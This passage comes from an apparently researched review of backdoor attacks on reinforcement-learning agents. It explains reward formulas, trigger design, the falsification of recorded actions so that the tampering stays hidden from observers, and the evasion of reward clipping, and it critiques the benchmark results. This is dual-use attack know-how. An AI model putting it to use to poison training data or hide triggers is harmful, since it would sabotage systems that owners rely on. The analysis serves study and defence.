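The larger bonus also distorts the robot's value estimates. The triggered state is now worth 6 to the robot, although the same state without the trigger is worth 10. Because a state's value affects the values of the states before it, the robot also undervalues the aisle leading to the pallet. Where the true future return is only 1, however, a bonus of 6 makes the robot greatly overvalue the triggered state, and it may take detours to collect more bonuses.

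In the *SleeperNets* paper, Rathbun and colleagues prove that no fixed value of c works for every task. In one example, the agent earns c for every step it survives, and the target action ends the run. With γ at 0.99, surviving is worth nearly 100c, so a single bonus of c is too small to make the agent choose the target action. In another example, a short route and a long route lead to the same goal. The long route gives the agent more chances to collect the bonus, and becomes the better choice if γ is greater than 1 − β, where β is the poisoning rate. With γ at 0.99, the attacker would have to poison more than 1 percent of steps to cause this. The paper's main experiments never exceeded 0.5 percent, so this second problem is mostly theoretical.

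The experiments show the same dilemma, though. In a simulated car-racing task, raising c from 5 to 10 increased *TrojDRL*'s success rate from 18 to 73 percent but reduced the agent's normal return from 96 to 27 percent of a clean agent's. These are averages over three training runs that varied widely, but an owner would be unlikely to accept an agent that had lost most of its performance.

### Cancelling the future

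*SleeperNets* removes the need to guess c by subtracting the future return from the reward. In a triggered state, the attacker sets the reward to

r′ = 1[a = a⁺] − γV(s′)

The first term is 1 if the agent took the target action a⁺ and 0 otherwise. V(s′) is the value of the next state. The agent calculates an action's return by adding γV(s′) to the reward, so the γV(s′) terms cancel and only the 1 or 0 is left.

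In the warehouse example, the two actions now compare as follows:

- braking: 0 − 10 + 10 = 0
- accelerating: 1 − 0 + 0 = 1

The robot learns to accelerate. It would do so even if braking led to a future return of 10,000, because the attacker would subtract that too.

One distortion remains. The triggered state is now worth 1 to the robot instead of 10, which would make the step before it look bad. The attacker therefore adds a correction to the previous reward:

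γ[V(s) − V(δ(s))]

This is the difference in value between the ordinary state s and its triggered version δ(s), discounted by one step. Here it is 0.99 × (10 − 1) = 8.91. The previous state then keeps the value it would have had without the trigger.

Rathbun and colleagues prove two theorems about this scheme. First, a policy is optimal in the triggered states if and only if it always takes the target action there. Second, a policy is optimal in the ordinary states of the poisoned task if and only if it is optimal in the original task. A learner that finds the best policy for the poisoned task will therefore have both the backdoor and full normal performance. With a fixed bonus, the attacker often has to trade one for the other.

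The proofs assume not only that triggers never occur naturally, but also that two different observations remain different once the attacker adds the trigger. A sticker that covered the only visible difference between two aisles would break this condition. The proofs also assume that the attacker knows the value of the agent's current policy in every state. Finally, the learner must reach an optimal policy, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network.

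A real attacker has to estimate the values. *SleeperNets* does this by adding up the discounted rewards in the rest of the recorded episode, so it needs the outer-loop access described earlier. A single episode gives a noisy estimate because the robot may have been lucky or unlucky.

The same experiments tested how much the cancellation matters by multiplying the subtracted future value by a factor α, where 0 means subtracting nothing and 1 means subtracting the whole estimate. In car racing, the success rate was at most 23 percent with α at 0 and at least 97 percent with α at 1. In Breakout, it was 100 percent at both values. The obstacle identified by the theory therefore exists in some tasks but not all.

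The cancellation also makes the attack easier to notice. If a task gives a reward of 1 per step and γ is 0.99, discounted future rewards can total almost 100, so the attacker may have to insert a reward of about −99 into a long series of 1s. Rathbun and colleagues give this as the main limitation of their method.

### Misreporting the action

Many training programs clip rewards to a fixed range for reasons unrelated to security. Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2025), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, found that clipping rewards to the task's normal range defeated the earlier attacks in most of their tests. In the video game Qbert, normal rewards lie between 0 and 1, but *TrojDRL* and *SleeperNets* inserted rewards as low as −5 and as high as 6.

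The warehouse example shows why the range of allowed rewards matters. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1, the attacker can lower the reward for braking only to 0 and raise the reward for accelerating only to 1. Braking is then worth 0 + 10 = 10 and accelerating 1 + 0 = 1, so no allowed reward can make accelerating worth more than braking.

Their attack, Q-Incept, gets around this by falsifying the record of what the agent did. After an episode ends, the attacker finds a step where the robot did well, such as braking in time for a pallet. The attacker adds the trigger to the recorded observation and changes the recorded action from "brake" to "accelerate". According to the record, the robot accelerated at the trigger and went on to collect 10. The attacker also gives this step the highest normal reward, which is 1. If the record of a triggered step keeps some other action, that step gets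 the lowest normal reward, which is 0. The robot now learns from these figures:

- braking: 0 + 10 = 10
- accelerating: 1 + 10 = 11

The robot learns to accelerate, and every reward is within the normal range. It never accelerated into a pallet during those steps, so someone watching the simulation would see nothing wrong. The override in *TrojDRL*, by contrast, would force the robot to accelerate and crash in the simulator, and the robot would learn from the crash not to accelerate.

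To choose which steps to alter, the attacker trains a separate network on the same episodes to estimate how good each action was. Steps that went unusually well are useful because the agent can learn to attribute the good result to the target action. Steps where the agent took a different action and it went badly are also useful, because they teach the agent that the alternatives to the target action are bad when the trigger is present.

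Rathbun and colleagues prove the same two guarantees for this approach as for *SleeperNets*, while keeping rewards in range. The proof covers an idealised version in which taking the target action actually leads to the outcome of the best action. Q-Incept only imitates this by editing the records, and it relies on estimates of which actions were best.

The imitation worked well in most of the tests. In the video game Frogger, with 0.3 percent of steps poisoned and all rewards in range, Q-Incept succeeded 100 percent of the time, *TrojDRL* 4 percent and *SleeperNets* never. In a simulated task of defending a computer network, Q-Incept reached 93 percent. A version that did everything except change the recorded actions stayed below 5 percent, so the false actions account for most of the effect.

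There were exceptions. *SleeperNets* still succeeded every time in Breakout, where the target action was to do nothing. Rathbun and colleagues suggest that this is because a player there can often stand still for several steps without doing worse. In terms of the warehouse example, the two future returns are almost equal, so a bonus of 1 is enough. Q-Incept, by contrast, succeeded only 62 percent of the time in a highway-merging task, even with 10 percent of steps poisoned. Rewards in that task are always positive, which rules out penalties, and a crash ends the episode immediately.

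Q-Incept also needs more access than *SleeperNets*, because it has to change recorded actions as well as observations and rewards. If the owner kept a separate log of the commands sent to the simulator, comparing it with the training records would expose the altered actions.

### Backdoors in stored datasets

Adding the trigger to some records in a stored dataset and lowering their rewards would discourage the agent from repeating the recorded actions, but wouldn't teach it which bad action to take. The attacker could search the dataset for low-reward actions and train the agent to prefer them, but most datasets come from reasonably competent policies, so even their worst actions may not be very harmful.

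*BAFFLE* finds harmful actions by training a second agent on the same data to get the lowest possible return. The action this agent would take in a given state is a good candidate for a harmful one. The attacker then adds the trigger to the state, records the harmful action and gives it a high reward.

This way of finding harmful actions especially suits offline learning, because a stored dataset already contains situations from later in a run. An agent that learned to fail by trial and error would fall over at the start of every run, so it would never learn how to fail in those later situations.

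The experiments covered nine offline learning algorithms on three robot tasks and one driving task, with 10 percent of the records altered. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents lost 3.4 percent of their return on average. When the trigger appeared for 20 steps, about 5 percent of a run, they lost between 47 and 65 percent, depending on the task. Showing the trigger for 20 steps in a row did more damage than scattering them through the run, which fits the idea that an agent can recover more easily from one mistake than from several in a row.

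Some offline algorithms make poisoning harder, although they weren't designed for security. One of them, CQL, lowers the estimated value of actions that differ from those in the dataset, because the data doesn't show what they would lead to. It may therefore assign a low value to an extremely harmful action even if the attacker gives that action a high reward.

Zhao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *CS-GBA*, designed an attack on such algorithms. They change the recorded action in small steps, each of which lowers its expected return. The final action is worse than the original but close enough to the data for the algorithm to accept it. They also keep the recorded next state, so the harmful action gets credit for what followed the original one, much as in Q-Incept.

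Their trigger sets one sensor reading to its 95th percentile, which is high but normal, and leaves related readings unchanged. For the warehouse robot, this might be a high reading for speed while the wheels turn slowly. Neither reading is unusual by itself, but they rarely occur together.

The attack alters 5 percent of the records, and it chooses them by their temporal-difference error:

| r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) |

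The temporal-difference error is the gap between the return that a trained network predicted for an action and the return estimated from what happened next. If the network predicted 10, but the step gave a reward of 1 and led to a state with a discounted value of 6, the new estimate is 7 and the error is 3. Algorithms that learn from this error adjust their estimates in proportion to it, so records with large errors have more influence on what the agent learns.

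In Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walking robot, an agent trained with CQL on data poisoned in this way earned a return of 3,430 without the trigger and 452 when the trigger appeared at every tenth step. When Zhao and colleagues chose the 5 percent of records at random, the triggered agent earned 2,972, so most of the drop depended on which records were poisoned. *BAFFLE*, with 10 percent of the records altered, reduced the return to 1,336.

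These results depend heavily on how often the trigger appears. When it appeared every 20 steps, the agent poisoned by *CS-GBA* still earned 3,166. An attacker who could show the trigger only occasionally would achieve little on this task.

Altering more records can also ruin the agent's normal performance. In Hopper, the one-legged robot, *BAFFLE* reduced the return without the trigger to 951, compared with 1,941 under *CS-GBA*. Zhao and colleagues present this as a weakness of the older attack, but the return under their own attack, *CS-GBA*, fell to 937 when they doubled the poisoning rate to 10 percent. It also fell to 978 when they kept the rate at 5 percent but used the kind of trigger they ascribe to *BAFFLE*, which sets a reading to its median value. A median value is common in ordinary data, so the agent confuses normal situations with triggered ones. This can happen when triggers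 are not as rare as the *SleeperNets* theorems assume.

### Why a few states can be enough

An attacker can also choose states by how much harm the target action would do there. Cui, Han and colleagues (2023), in *BadRL*, give each state an attack value:

attack value = Q*(s, best action) − Q*(s, target action)

Q* is the return under the best possible policy. In front of the pallet, the attack value is 10 − 0 = 10. In an empty aisle, accelerating barely reduces the return, so the attack value is near zero. The attacker poisons only the states with the highest attack values, and later shows the trigger only in such states.

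This reduces the number of times the trigger has to appear. In Breakout, the attack succeeded every time after poisoning 0.003 percent of training steps. The agent's return fell by 85 percent when the trigger appeared in fewer than one in 200 test states. *TrojDRL* succeeded 27 percent of the time and reduced the return by 3 percent, with the same poisoning rate and about twice as many triggered test states.

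The attack is hard to use on proprietary tasks because the attacker must estimate Q*. Cui and colleagues argue that someone attacking a self-driving car could collect driving data in a similar area, but this would not help against a robot in a private warehouse.

However, choosing harmful states makes a fixed bonus less effective, because a high attack value means a large difference between the two future returns. In some tasks, *BadRL* uses an even smaller bonus than *TrojDRL*, equal to the lowest positive reward that the task normally gives. In its strongest form, it compensates by overriding the agent's actions. It also adjusts the trigger until training on triggered observations changes the network's weights in much the same direction as training on ordinary ones. Ordinary training, which might otherwise gradually erase the backdoor, then helps to preserve it.

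The choice of states is probably not the main reason why so little poisoning is enough. In the *SleeperNets* experiments, Rathbun and colleagues tested *BadRL* with a simple handmade trigger instead of the adjusted one. At equal poisoning rates, it did worse than *TrojDRL* in all six tasks, and its success rates ranged from 0.2 percent in highway merging to 99.3 percent in Breakout. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the test added the trigger to every state, while *BadRL* trains the agent to respond only in selected ones. But the result suggests that the adjusted trigger accounts for much of *BadRL*'s effectiveness.

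### What the poisoning rates measure

The published rates range from 0.002 to 10 percent, but they are not all percentages of the same thing.

| Attack | Reported rate | Percentage of what | What the attacker changes each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TrojDRL* | 0.025% | States seen during training | Observation and reward, and the action in the strong version |
| *SleeperNets* | Under 0.05% | Time steps during training | Observation, reward and the previous step's reward |
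| Q-Incept | 0.05% to 10% | Time steps during training | Observation, action, reward and the previous step's reward |
| *BadRL* | 0.002% to 0.003% | Time steps during training | Observation and reward, and the action in the strong version |
| *BAFFLE* | 10% | Records in a stored dataset | Observation, action and reward |
| *CS-GBA* | 5% | Records in a stored dataset | Observation, action and reward |

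Before training, Rathbun and colleagues capped the share of steps that *SleeperNets* could poison. The cap was 0.005 percent for a Bitcoin-trading task, 0.03 percent for the two Atari games, and 0.5 percent, ten times the headline rate, for car racing, highway merging and the Safety Car driving task. During training, they stopped poisoning whenever the success rate reached 100 percent, so the share they actually used could be much lower, such as 0.001 percent in Breakout. An attacker could do the same only by monitoring the agent's response to the trigger throughout training.

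Suppliers of poisoned datasets have no such feedback, which may be one reason their poisoning rates are so much higher. The difference is smaller in absolute terms, because trial-and-error training involves far more steps than most stored datasets contain. Poisoning 5 percent of a million-record dataset means altering 50,000 records, while *TrojDRL* altered 20,000 states. *BadRL*'s rate of 0.003 percent would mean altering 2,400 states in a run as long as *TrojDRL*'s.

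An attack with a low poisoning rate can still be easy to spot. *SleeperNets* alters very few steps, but some of its false rewards may be far outside the normal range, where a simple check would find them. The attack on the simulated vehicle instead spread tiny changes across the 400 recorded rewards, so its poisoning rate would be close to 100 percent, but no single reward would look wrong.

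## How well do the attacks work across benchmark tasks?

Researchers have no standard test for backdoors in agents. Each team picks its own tasks, triggers and target actions, so an attack's success rate in one paper is a poor guide to how well it would work elsewhere. Studies that run several attacks under the same conditions are more informative. Li and colleagues ran one of the broadest, comparing their own attack, *TooBadRL*, with five others on nine tasks, using three learning algorithms.

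### Nine small control tasks

In all nine tasks, the agent reads a short list of numbers, such as positions, angles and speeds. Four are textbook problems: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), swinging up a two-part pendulum (Acrobot), rocking an underpowered car up a hill (MountainCar) and holding a pendulum upright (Pendulum). In LunarLander the agent lands a spacecraft, and in BipedalWalker it walks over uneven ground. The other three use simulated robots: a one-legged hopper (Hopper), a runner (Half-Cheetah) and an arm that moves to a target (Reacher).

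The learning algorithms PPO, TRPO and A2C all make an action more likely if it led to a better result than expected. PPO and TRPO also limit how much the policy can change in one update.

Returns in these tasks have very different scales, so Li and colleagues convert them to a normal score:

normal score = (return − worst return) / (best return − worst return)

The worst and best returns are the lowest and highest observed for the task. If they are −100 and 300, an agent that earns a return of 200 scores 0.75. Li and colleagues then combine the normal score N and the attack success rate S into a harmonic mean, 2NS/(N + S), which stays close to the smaller of the two. An agent with a perfect normal score and an attack success rate of 0.1 gets 0.18.

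The rival attacks were *TrojDRL*, *BadRL*, PAIT, TW-DRL and *UNIDOOR*. PAIT uses triggers that resemble ordinary observations. TW-DRL is adapted from a watermark, a hidden response that lets owners prove a policy is theirs. *UNIDOOR* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) adjusts its false rewards during training. Li and colleagues cite *SleeperNets* but did not include it in the comparison.

### Three choices about the trigger

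*TooBadRL* tunes when the trigger first appears in training, which input carries it and what value that input takes.

Poisoning an agent too early can prevent it from learning its task, so the attack waits until performance levels off. It evaluates the agent at regular intervals and uses a statistical test to compare the latest group of scores with the previous group. Poisoning starts once the test finds no significant improvement. In Li and colleagues' example, which has five scores in each group, the test finds a significant improvement only if every new score is higher than the corresponding earlier one, so one unlucky evaluation can trigger the poisoning.

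The attack chooses the input for its trigger using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among the members of a team. Suppose a warehouse robot reads only its speed and its distance from an obstacle. It brakes with probability 0.2 when both readings are replaced by their averages. Restoring the true speed raises this to 0.3, restoring the true distance raises it to 0.7, and restoring both raises it to 0.9. Distance adds 0.5 on its own and 0.6 when the true speed is already restored, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.55. The Shapley value for speed is only 0.15, so the attacker would put the trigger in the distance reading.

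Finally, the attack searches for the value of that reading which makes the target action most likely. It starts in the middle of the permitted range and repeatedly moves the value in the direction that raises the action's probability.

In Hopper, the combined score depended heavily on the trigger value: it was 0.98 with the tuned value, 0.73 with the midpoint of the observed range, 0.41 with the maximum and 0.16 with a random value. Altering more inputs did not help overall. In BipedalWalker, putting triggers in every input raised the success rate from 98 to nearly 100 percent but lowered the normal score from 0.98 to 0.93.

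The search for a trigger value has two problems. It needs the gradients of the agent's policy network, although Li and colleagues say that their attacker does not know the network's structure or weights. It also runs before the backdoor exists, on a policy that has so far trained without poisoning. The chosen value may therefore push even an unpoisoned agent towards the target action, in which case some of the measured success comes from the agent's ordinary fragility rather than the backdoor. Showing the trigger to an unpoisoned agent, as *TrojDRL* did, would measure how much, but the main comparison has no such figures.

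### Results under three algorithms

The table gives the results for *TooBadRL*, averaged over ten training runs.

| Task | Success, PPO | Success, TRPO | Success, A2C | Normal score, PPO | Normal score, A2C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 100% | 87% | 74% | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Acrobot | 95% | 84% | 71% | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| MountainCar | 100% | 88% | 72% | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Pendulum | 90% | 74% | 65% | 0.94 | 0.70 |
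| LunarLander | 87% | 72% | 54% | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| BipedalWalker | 95% | 69% | 58% | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| Hopper | 98% | 78% | 59% | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| Reacher | 92% | 78% | 56% | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Half-Cheetah | 89% | 76% | 54% | 0.82 | 0.57 |

The learning algorithm affected attack success more than the task did. *TooBadRL*'s success rate averaged 94 percent with PPO, 78 percent with TRPO and 63 percent with A2C. The five rival attacks also did worse with A2C than with PPO in every task, so the drop isn't specific to *TooBadRL*. Normal scores fell too, which suggests that the A2C agents learned both their task and the backdoor less well. Without normal scores for A2C agents trained without the attack, we cannot tell how much of that fall the attack caused.

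Li and colleagues' attack had some effect in all 27 combinations of task and algorithm, but the results don't support their stronger conclusion that it is robust whatever the learning algorithm. For example, if each step were independent, an attacker who needs a LunarLander agent to obey ten times in a row would succeed about 25 percent of the time with PPO and 0.2 percent with A2C.

The competing attacks' success rates varied much more between tasks. With PPO, PAIT succeeded 96 percent of the time in CartPole, 2 percent in Hopper and 0.03 percent in BipedalWalker. Most of the agents did not learn to respond to its triggers, which were supposed to be the hardest to notice.

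PPO, TRPO and A2C are closely related, so a method that works on them may not transfer to other kinds of agent, which may be harder still to attack. *TrojanTO* reports that existing attacks are largely ineffective against trajectory optimisation models, which are large networks that treat a run as a sequence and predict the next action. It attributes this to their sequence modelling and their size. These models are not immune, as the paper also introduces an attack designed for them.

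### Errors in the published figures

The introduction to the second version of the *TooBadRL* paper gives success rates of 0.9994 for Acrobot and 0.9711 for Pendulum, but the main table gives 0.9478 and 0.8986. The higher numbers are actually combined scores from separate experiments on the trigger settings, which averaged five runs instead of ten.

The average success rate for Half-Cheetah is also wrong. The table gives 0.8287, but the mean of the three rows above it is 0.7318. With this correction, *TrojDRL* has the highest success rate in that task, at 0.7517. The three averages for TW-DRL in the same row are in the wrong columns.

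Some of the combined scores are impossible. The combined score is a harmonic mean, and the harmonic mean of two positive numbers is always less than twice the smaller one. *TrojDRL* has a success rate of 0.0379 in LunarLander with A2C, so its combined score must be below 0.08, but the table lists 0.2089.

This affects the paper's main claim, that *TooBadRL* has the best combined score in all nine tasks. Its reported lead is less than 0.005 in LunarLander, Pendulum and Half-Cheetah. When the combined scores are recalculated from the published normal scores and success rates, TW-DRL leads in Pendulum, 0.83 to 0.81, and *UNIDOOR* ties with *TooBadRL* in LunarLander. *TooBadRL* still does well, particularly in Hopper, but the ranking is less clear than the paper suggests.

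### Can an attacker avoid choosing the reward by hand?

Ma and colleagues noted that a fixed bonus may be too small in one task and large enough to ruin the agent in another. They ran *TrojDRL* with a range of bonuses on 38 combinations of trigger and target action across six tasks, and no single bonus worked for all of them. Raising the bonus generally made the backdoor stronger and the agent worse at its normal task.

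Their attack uses this relationship to find a suitable bonus during training. It tracks a running average of the agent's normal return:

new average = β × old average + (1 − β) × latest return

With β at 0.9, a single bad run lowers the average by only a tenth of the shortfall. After an initial period of clean training, the attack monitors this average and the success rate, and adjusts the bonus when either is too low. It changes the bonus as rarely as possible because frequent changes can destabilise training.

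Ma and colleagues also explain why attacks on robots often have to force the target action. A Hopper agent controls three joints. If each command can range from −1 to 1 and has to be within 0.05 of the target, fewer than one in 8,000 random actions will match, so an attacker who only rewarded matches would almost never have one to reward.

*UNIDOOR* tested its attack on 11 tasks with 53 backdoor designs and three learning algorithms. Li and colleagues' comparison provides an outside check, although the two papers share an author. With PPO, *UNIDOOR* succeeded more than 85 percent of the time in six of the nine tasks, but only 61 percent of the time in Hopper. Automatic adjustment therefore removes much of the guesswork, but the attack still works better on some tasks than on others.

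### An attack that changes only rewards

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in RL*, measured the loss in return instead of counting target actions. Their attacker changes only the rewards in the agent's stored experience. The trigger is a situation that the agent sometimes reaches on its own, so no one inserts it during training. For Hopper it is a head angle between 3 and 4 degrees, and for Walker2D, a two-legged robot, it is leaning back more than 34 degrees.

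The attacker first trains an honest policy, then defines a target policy that copies it except in triggered states, where it takes an action that makes the robot fall. The false rewards have to make each target action better than the alternatives by a margin ε. The attack looks for small reward changes Δ that achieve this by minimising

½ Σ Δ(s, a)² + (ρ/2) Σ max(0, Q(s, a) + ε − Q(s, π†(s)))²

π† is the target policy, and the second sum covers all other actions. The first term penalises large changes to the rewards. The second term is zero wherever the target action already leads by at least ε, and ρ weights any shortfall.

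The next table shows the change in return relative to an honest agent under the same conditions, averaged over five runs.

| Margin ε | CartPole, no trigger | CartPole, trigger | Hopper, no trigger | Hopper, trigger | Walker2D, no trigger | Walker2D, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −2% | −22% | −7% | −85% | −5% | −71% |
| 0.5 | −2% | −26% | −2% | −82% | −26% | −85% |
| 4 | −1% | −71% | −19% | −79% | −24% | −89% |

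The abstract reports losses in normal return of 2.18 percent for Hopper and 4.59 percent for Walker2D, but these figures come from different margins, 0.5 for Hopper and 0.25 for Walker2D. With a margin of 0.5, Walker2D lost about a quarter of its normal return, which an owner would probably notice. CartPole needed a margin of 4 before the trigger did much damage. A real attacker would have to find the right margin for each task.

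Unlike *TooBadRL*, these experiments tested the trigger on an unpoisoned agent. In Hopper, that agent scored 3,449 with the trigger and 3,486 without it, so the later collapse in score came from the poisoning.

In a separate CartPole experiment, Zhang and colleagues compared their attack with three simpler ones. All four cut the score from about 500 to 16 or less, but the new attack made smaller changes to the rewards. In triggered states, its measure of total change was 1.64, compared with 4.00 to 9.99 for the others, because it spreads changes over many ordinary states.

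Zhang and colleagues describe the attacker as knowing nothing about the learning algorithm or the environment, but the attacker must first train an honest policy, which requires access to the task or a good copy of it. They acknowledge that making a robot fall is relatively easy, and suggest redirecting it to a different task as a harder test.

### Do common training aids change the risk?

Agents can lose the ability to learn as training goes on, a problem known as plasticity loss. Developers use techniques to prevent it, such as limiting the size of the network's weights or resetting inactive neurons. *Angel or Demon* tested how seven of these techniques affect the attacks *TrojDRL*, *BadRL*, *SleeperNets* and *UNIDOOR*.

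The study covers 14,664 training runs. Of these, 9,024 cover every combination of two kinds of attack, eight settings (each of the seven techniques, plus no technique), 47 backdoor designs, four attack methods and three random seeds. The other 5,640 runs test combinations of techniques. The study uses the same nine tasks as *TooBadRL*, and one researcher worked on this study, *TooBadRL* and *UNIDOOR*, so the three are not fully independent.

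Some attacks poison the agent while the developer trains it from scratch. In others, the attacker downloads a finished agent, trains it further on poisoned experience and uploads it again. The second kind worked much less well on the three robot tasks, where average success without any technique was 18 percent, compared with 60 percent from scratch. A finished agent's weights already encode its task, and the new training has to disturb them to add the backdoor.

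Most defenses reduced the success of attacks on finished agents. Clipping the weights produced the largest average reduction, 17 percent, but it is weak protection because it also lowered the robots' normal score from 0.75 to 0.54. For LunarLander and BipedalWalker, clipping raised the attacks' average success rate from 23 to 28 percent.

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) was the technique that clearly made matters worse. Ordinary training changes the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. SAM first takes a small step in the opposite direction, where the error is higher, calculates the correction there, and applies it to the original weights. This favours solutions that still work when the weights change slightly.

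| Tasks | From scratch, no technique | From scratch, SAM | Finished agent, no technique | Finished agent, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four textbook tasks | 70% | 70% | 74% | 68% |
| LunarLander and BipedalWalker | 61% | 58% | 23% | 30% |
| Three robots | 60% | 60% | 18% | 33% |

*Angel or Demon* explains the increase by the unusual shape of the error around a backdoor. A few triggered examples with large false rewards produce steep, narrow changes in the error. SAM's extra step makes the correction for these examples larger, so the backdoor forms faster and competes less with the normal task. Under simplifying assumptions, SAM multiplies the influence of a triggered example by

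1 + ρλ‖r‖² / ‖g‖³

where ρ is the length of SAM's extra step (not the ρ in the previous formula), λ is how sharply the error curves in the direction of the backdoor, g is the gradient for the whole batch of examples, and r is the part of g that does not point in that direction. With ρ at 0.05, λ at 10, ‖g‖ at 1 and ‖r‖² at 0.9, each triggered example counts 1.45 times as much.

The formula is only part of the explanation, because it applies equally to training from scratch, where SAM had almost no effect on attack success. According to the study, an agent trained from scratch has enough flexibility to learn the backdoor with or without SAM. The increase on the robot tasks came mostly from *TrojDRL*, whose success rate rose from 34 to 78 percent, while that of *SleeperNets* fell from 10 to 8 percent.

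Combining SAM with weight clipping and spectral normalisation, which limits how strongly a layer can amplify its input, raised average attack success on the robots to 42 percent and their normal score from 0.75 to 0.92. Someone attacking a finished agent could use these techniques even if its developer had not, so avoiding SAM during development would do little to prevent such an attack.

### Near-perfect results on Atari

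*Toward Subspace-Perturbed Trajectory-Aware Backdoor Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* introduces SpecDRL and reports almost 100 percent success on 12 Atari games while maintaining normal performance. SpecDRL poisons the steps that most influence learning and adjusts the rewards to keep the agent's value estimates consistent, much as *SleeperNets* does.

SpecDRL hides its trigger in the kinds of change to which the agent is least sensitive. This is nearly the reverse of *TooBadRL*, which alters the input that influences the agent most. Using an influential input makes the backdoor easier to learn, while SpecDRL's approach makes the trigger less noticeable and probably interferes less with normal play. Both can work, which suggests there is no single best place for a trigger. The results can't be compared directly, because *TooBadRL* was tested on short lists of readings and SpecDRL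 on games with many pixels.

### What does a success rate measure?

A success rate measures how often the agent takes the action the attacker wanted. It doesn't measure harm, so the robot that brakes in an empty aisle still counts as a success. Vyas and colleagues also report an effectiveness rate.

*Angel or Demon* defends the attack success rate because it allows comparison across tasks with different scoring systems, and says there is a consensus in the field that the rate is linked to risk. Most of the papers it cites for this present new attacks and use the same measure. The study also reports backdoored agents' scores in six tasks, which are better evidence of harm.

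| Task | Random actions | Backdoored agent, no trigger | Backdoored agent, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 18 | 498 | 8 |
| Acrobot | 4 | 97 | 0 |
| MountainCar | 2,711 | 9,892 | 0 |
| Pendulum | −1,410 | −138 | −1,379 |
| LunarLander | −175 | 244 | −883 |
| BipedalWalker | −114 | 214 | −122 |

The trigger ruined performance in every task. In LunarLander, the attacker made the agent fire its main engine continuously, and it did far worse than an agent acting at random. These are severe cases because the attacker chose harmful actions and could keep the trigger on. A backdoor that made the lander fire its engine once, high above the ground, could have the same attack success rate and cause almost no damage.

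Success rates also need to be compared with how often an agent without a backdoor would take the target action. CartPole has only two actions, left and right, and such an agent uses both about equally often to keep the pole balanced. An attack with "right" as its target would score around 50 percent even if it had no effect. A robot with several joints would almost never match a target action by chance, so a 50 percent success rate there is evidence that the attack controls the robot. Averaging across both kinds of task hides this difference.

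The rate also applies only when the trigger is present. In most of these experiments, the researchers insert the trigger by overwriting a number in the agent's observation. One trigger in *Angel or Demon* sets CartPole's position reading to −4.8, although a run normally ends when the cart is 2.4 units from the centre. A normal run would therefore never set off the backdoor by accident, but a basic range check would catch the false reading. On a real machine, an attacker would have to falsify a sensor reading at the right moment, and an attacker with that much access might not need a backdoor.

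Li and colleagues tested the effect of imprecise triggers. With random errors of up to 0.01, the combined score stayed at about 0.97, but with errors of up to 0.10 it fell close to or below 0.20 in several tasks. However, they added the errors while searching for the trigger value, before planting the backdoor, so the test does not show what happens if the trained agent receives a slightly wrong value.

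The settings that researchers choose for rival attacks can matter as much as the attacks themselves. With PPO, *BadRL* averaged 71 percent success on the three robot tasks in the *TooBadRL* comparison but 2.5 percent in *Angel or Demon*, which removed *BadRL*'s method for adjusting the trigger. *SleeperNets* averaged 49 percent on the same robots in *Angel or Demon*, far below the results in its own paper. *Angel or Demon* subtracted only half of the estimated future return, although cancelling all of it is central to the attack. Differences in tasks and triggers also contribute, so neither comparison shows which attack is best when each is set up well.

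### No patients or power lines

*TooBadRL* lists healthcare and smart grids among the uses of reinforcement learning in its abstract, but none of its nine tasks involves either. The references it gives for these uses are only loosely related to them. It cites AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, for healthcare, and a system for sensors that run without batteries for energy management.

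Zhang and colleagues also mention healthcare but test only CartPole and two simulated robots. *Angel or Demon* uses the same nine tasks as *TooBadRL* in its main experiments and two multi-agent games in its additional ones. SpecDRL was tested on Atari. Rathbun and colleagues tested Q-Incept more widely, on games, driving, navigation and the defence of a computer network, but not on medical treatment or electricity.

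The benchmarks differ from healthcare and smart-grid control in ways that affect an attack. Most of the benchmark agents learn by trial and error in a simulator that the attacker can poison repeatedly, while a treatment policy usually learns from a fixed archive of patient records. A grid controller may have thousands of inputs and work alongside protective equipment that can override it. High success rates in CartPole or Hopper show that the learning algorithms can acquire a backdoor, but they are not estimates of how often an attack on a hospital or power grid would succeed.

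## Can a backdoor planted in simulation control a real robot?

Two research teams have planted backdoors in simulation and then triggered them on real robots. One team built the wheeled robot that crashed at an intersection. The other used a printed patch on the floor to make a robot do what the attacker wanted in 83.5 percent of trials. Both teams used research robots in tidy indoor spaces, and the first did not measure a success rate on its real robot.

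### From simulator to hardware

Training on a physical robot is slow and risky, so developers often train a policy in simulation and copy it to the robot unchanged. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Tang, Abbatematteo et al., 2024) surveys the methods that make this work.

One method is to measure the real robot and correct the simulator to match. Engineers at the RAI Institute, a robotics research organisation, dropped their robot to see how its wheels bounced, and modelled its power system from the motors to the battery.

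Another is domain randomisation, in which the simulator varies the world during training. For a warehouse robot, it might change the grip of the floor, the weight of the load and the noise in the camera from one run to the next. A policy that copes with all these versions is more likely to cope with the real warehouse, even if none of them matches it exactly.

An attacker can also apply domain randomisation to the trigger. Varying its size and position during training makes the agent more likely to recognise a real object that looks slightly different from the simulated one. Domain randomisation also helps hide the attack, because developers who use it expect strange images and commands that misfire.

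### Learned control in commercial robots

Tang and colleagues rate learned control on a scale from 0, for methods tested only in simulation, to 5, for methods used in commercial products. Four-legged walking had reached level 5 by 2024. *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning*, from Boston Dynamics, describes adding a learned policy to Spot, a four-legged robot that inspects factories and mines. The Spot fleet had by then walked more than 250,000 kilometres. The policy works alongside a conventional controller, which still handles the parts of walking that engineers know how to program. A backdoor in the policy would therefore give an attacker only partial control of the legs.

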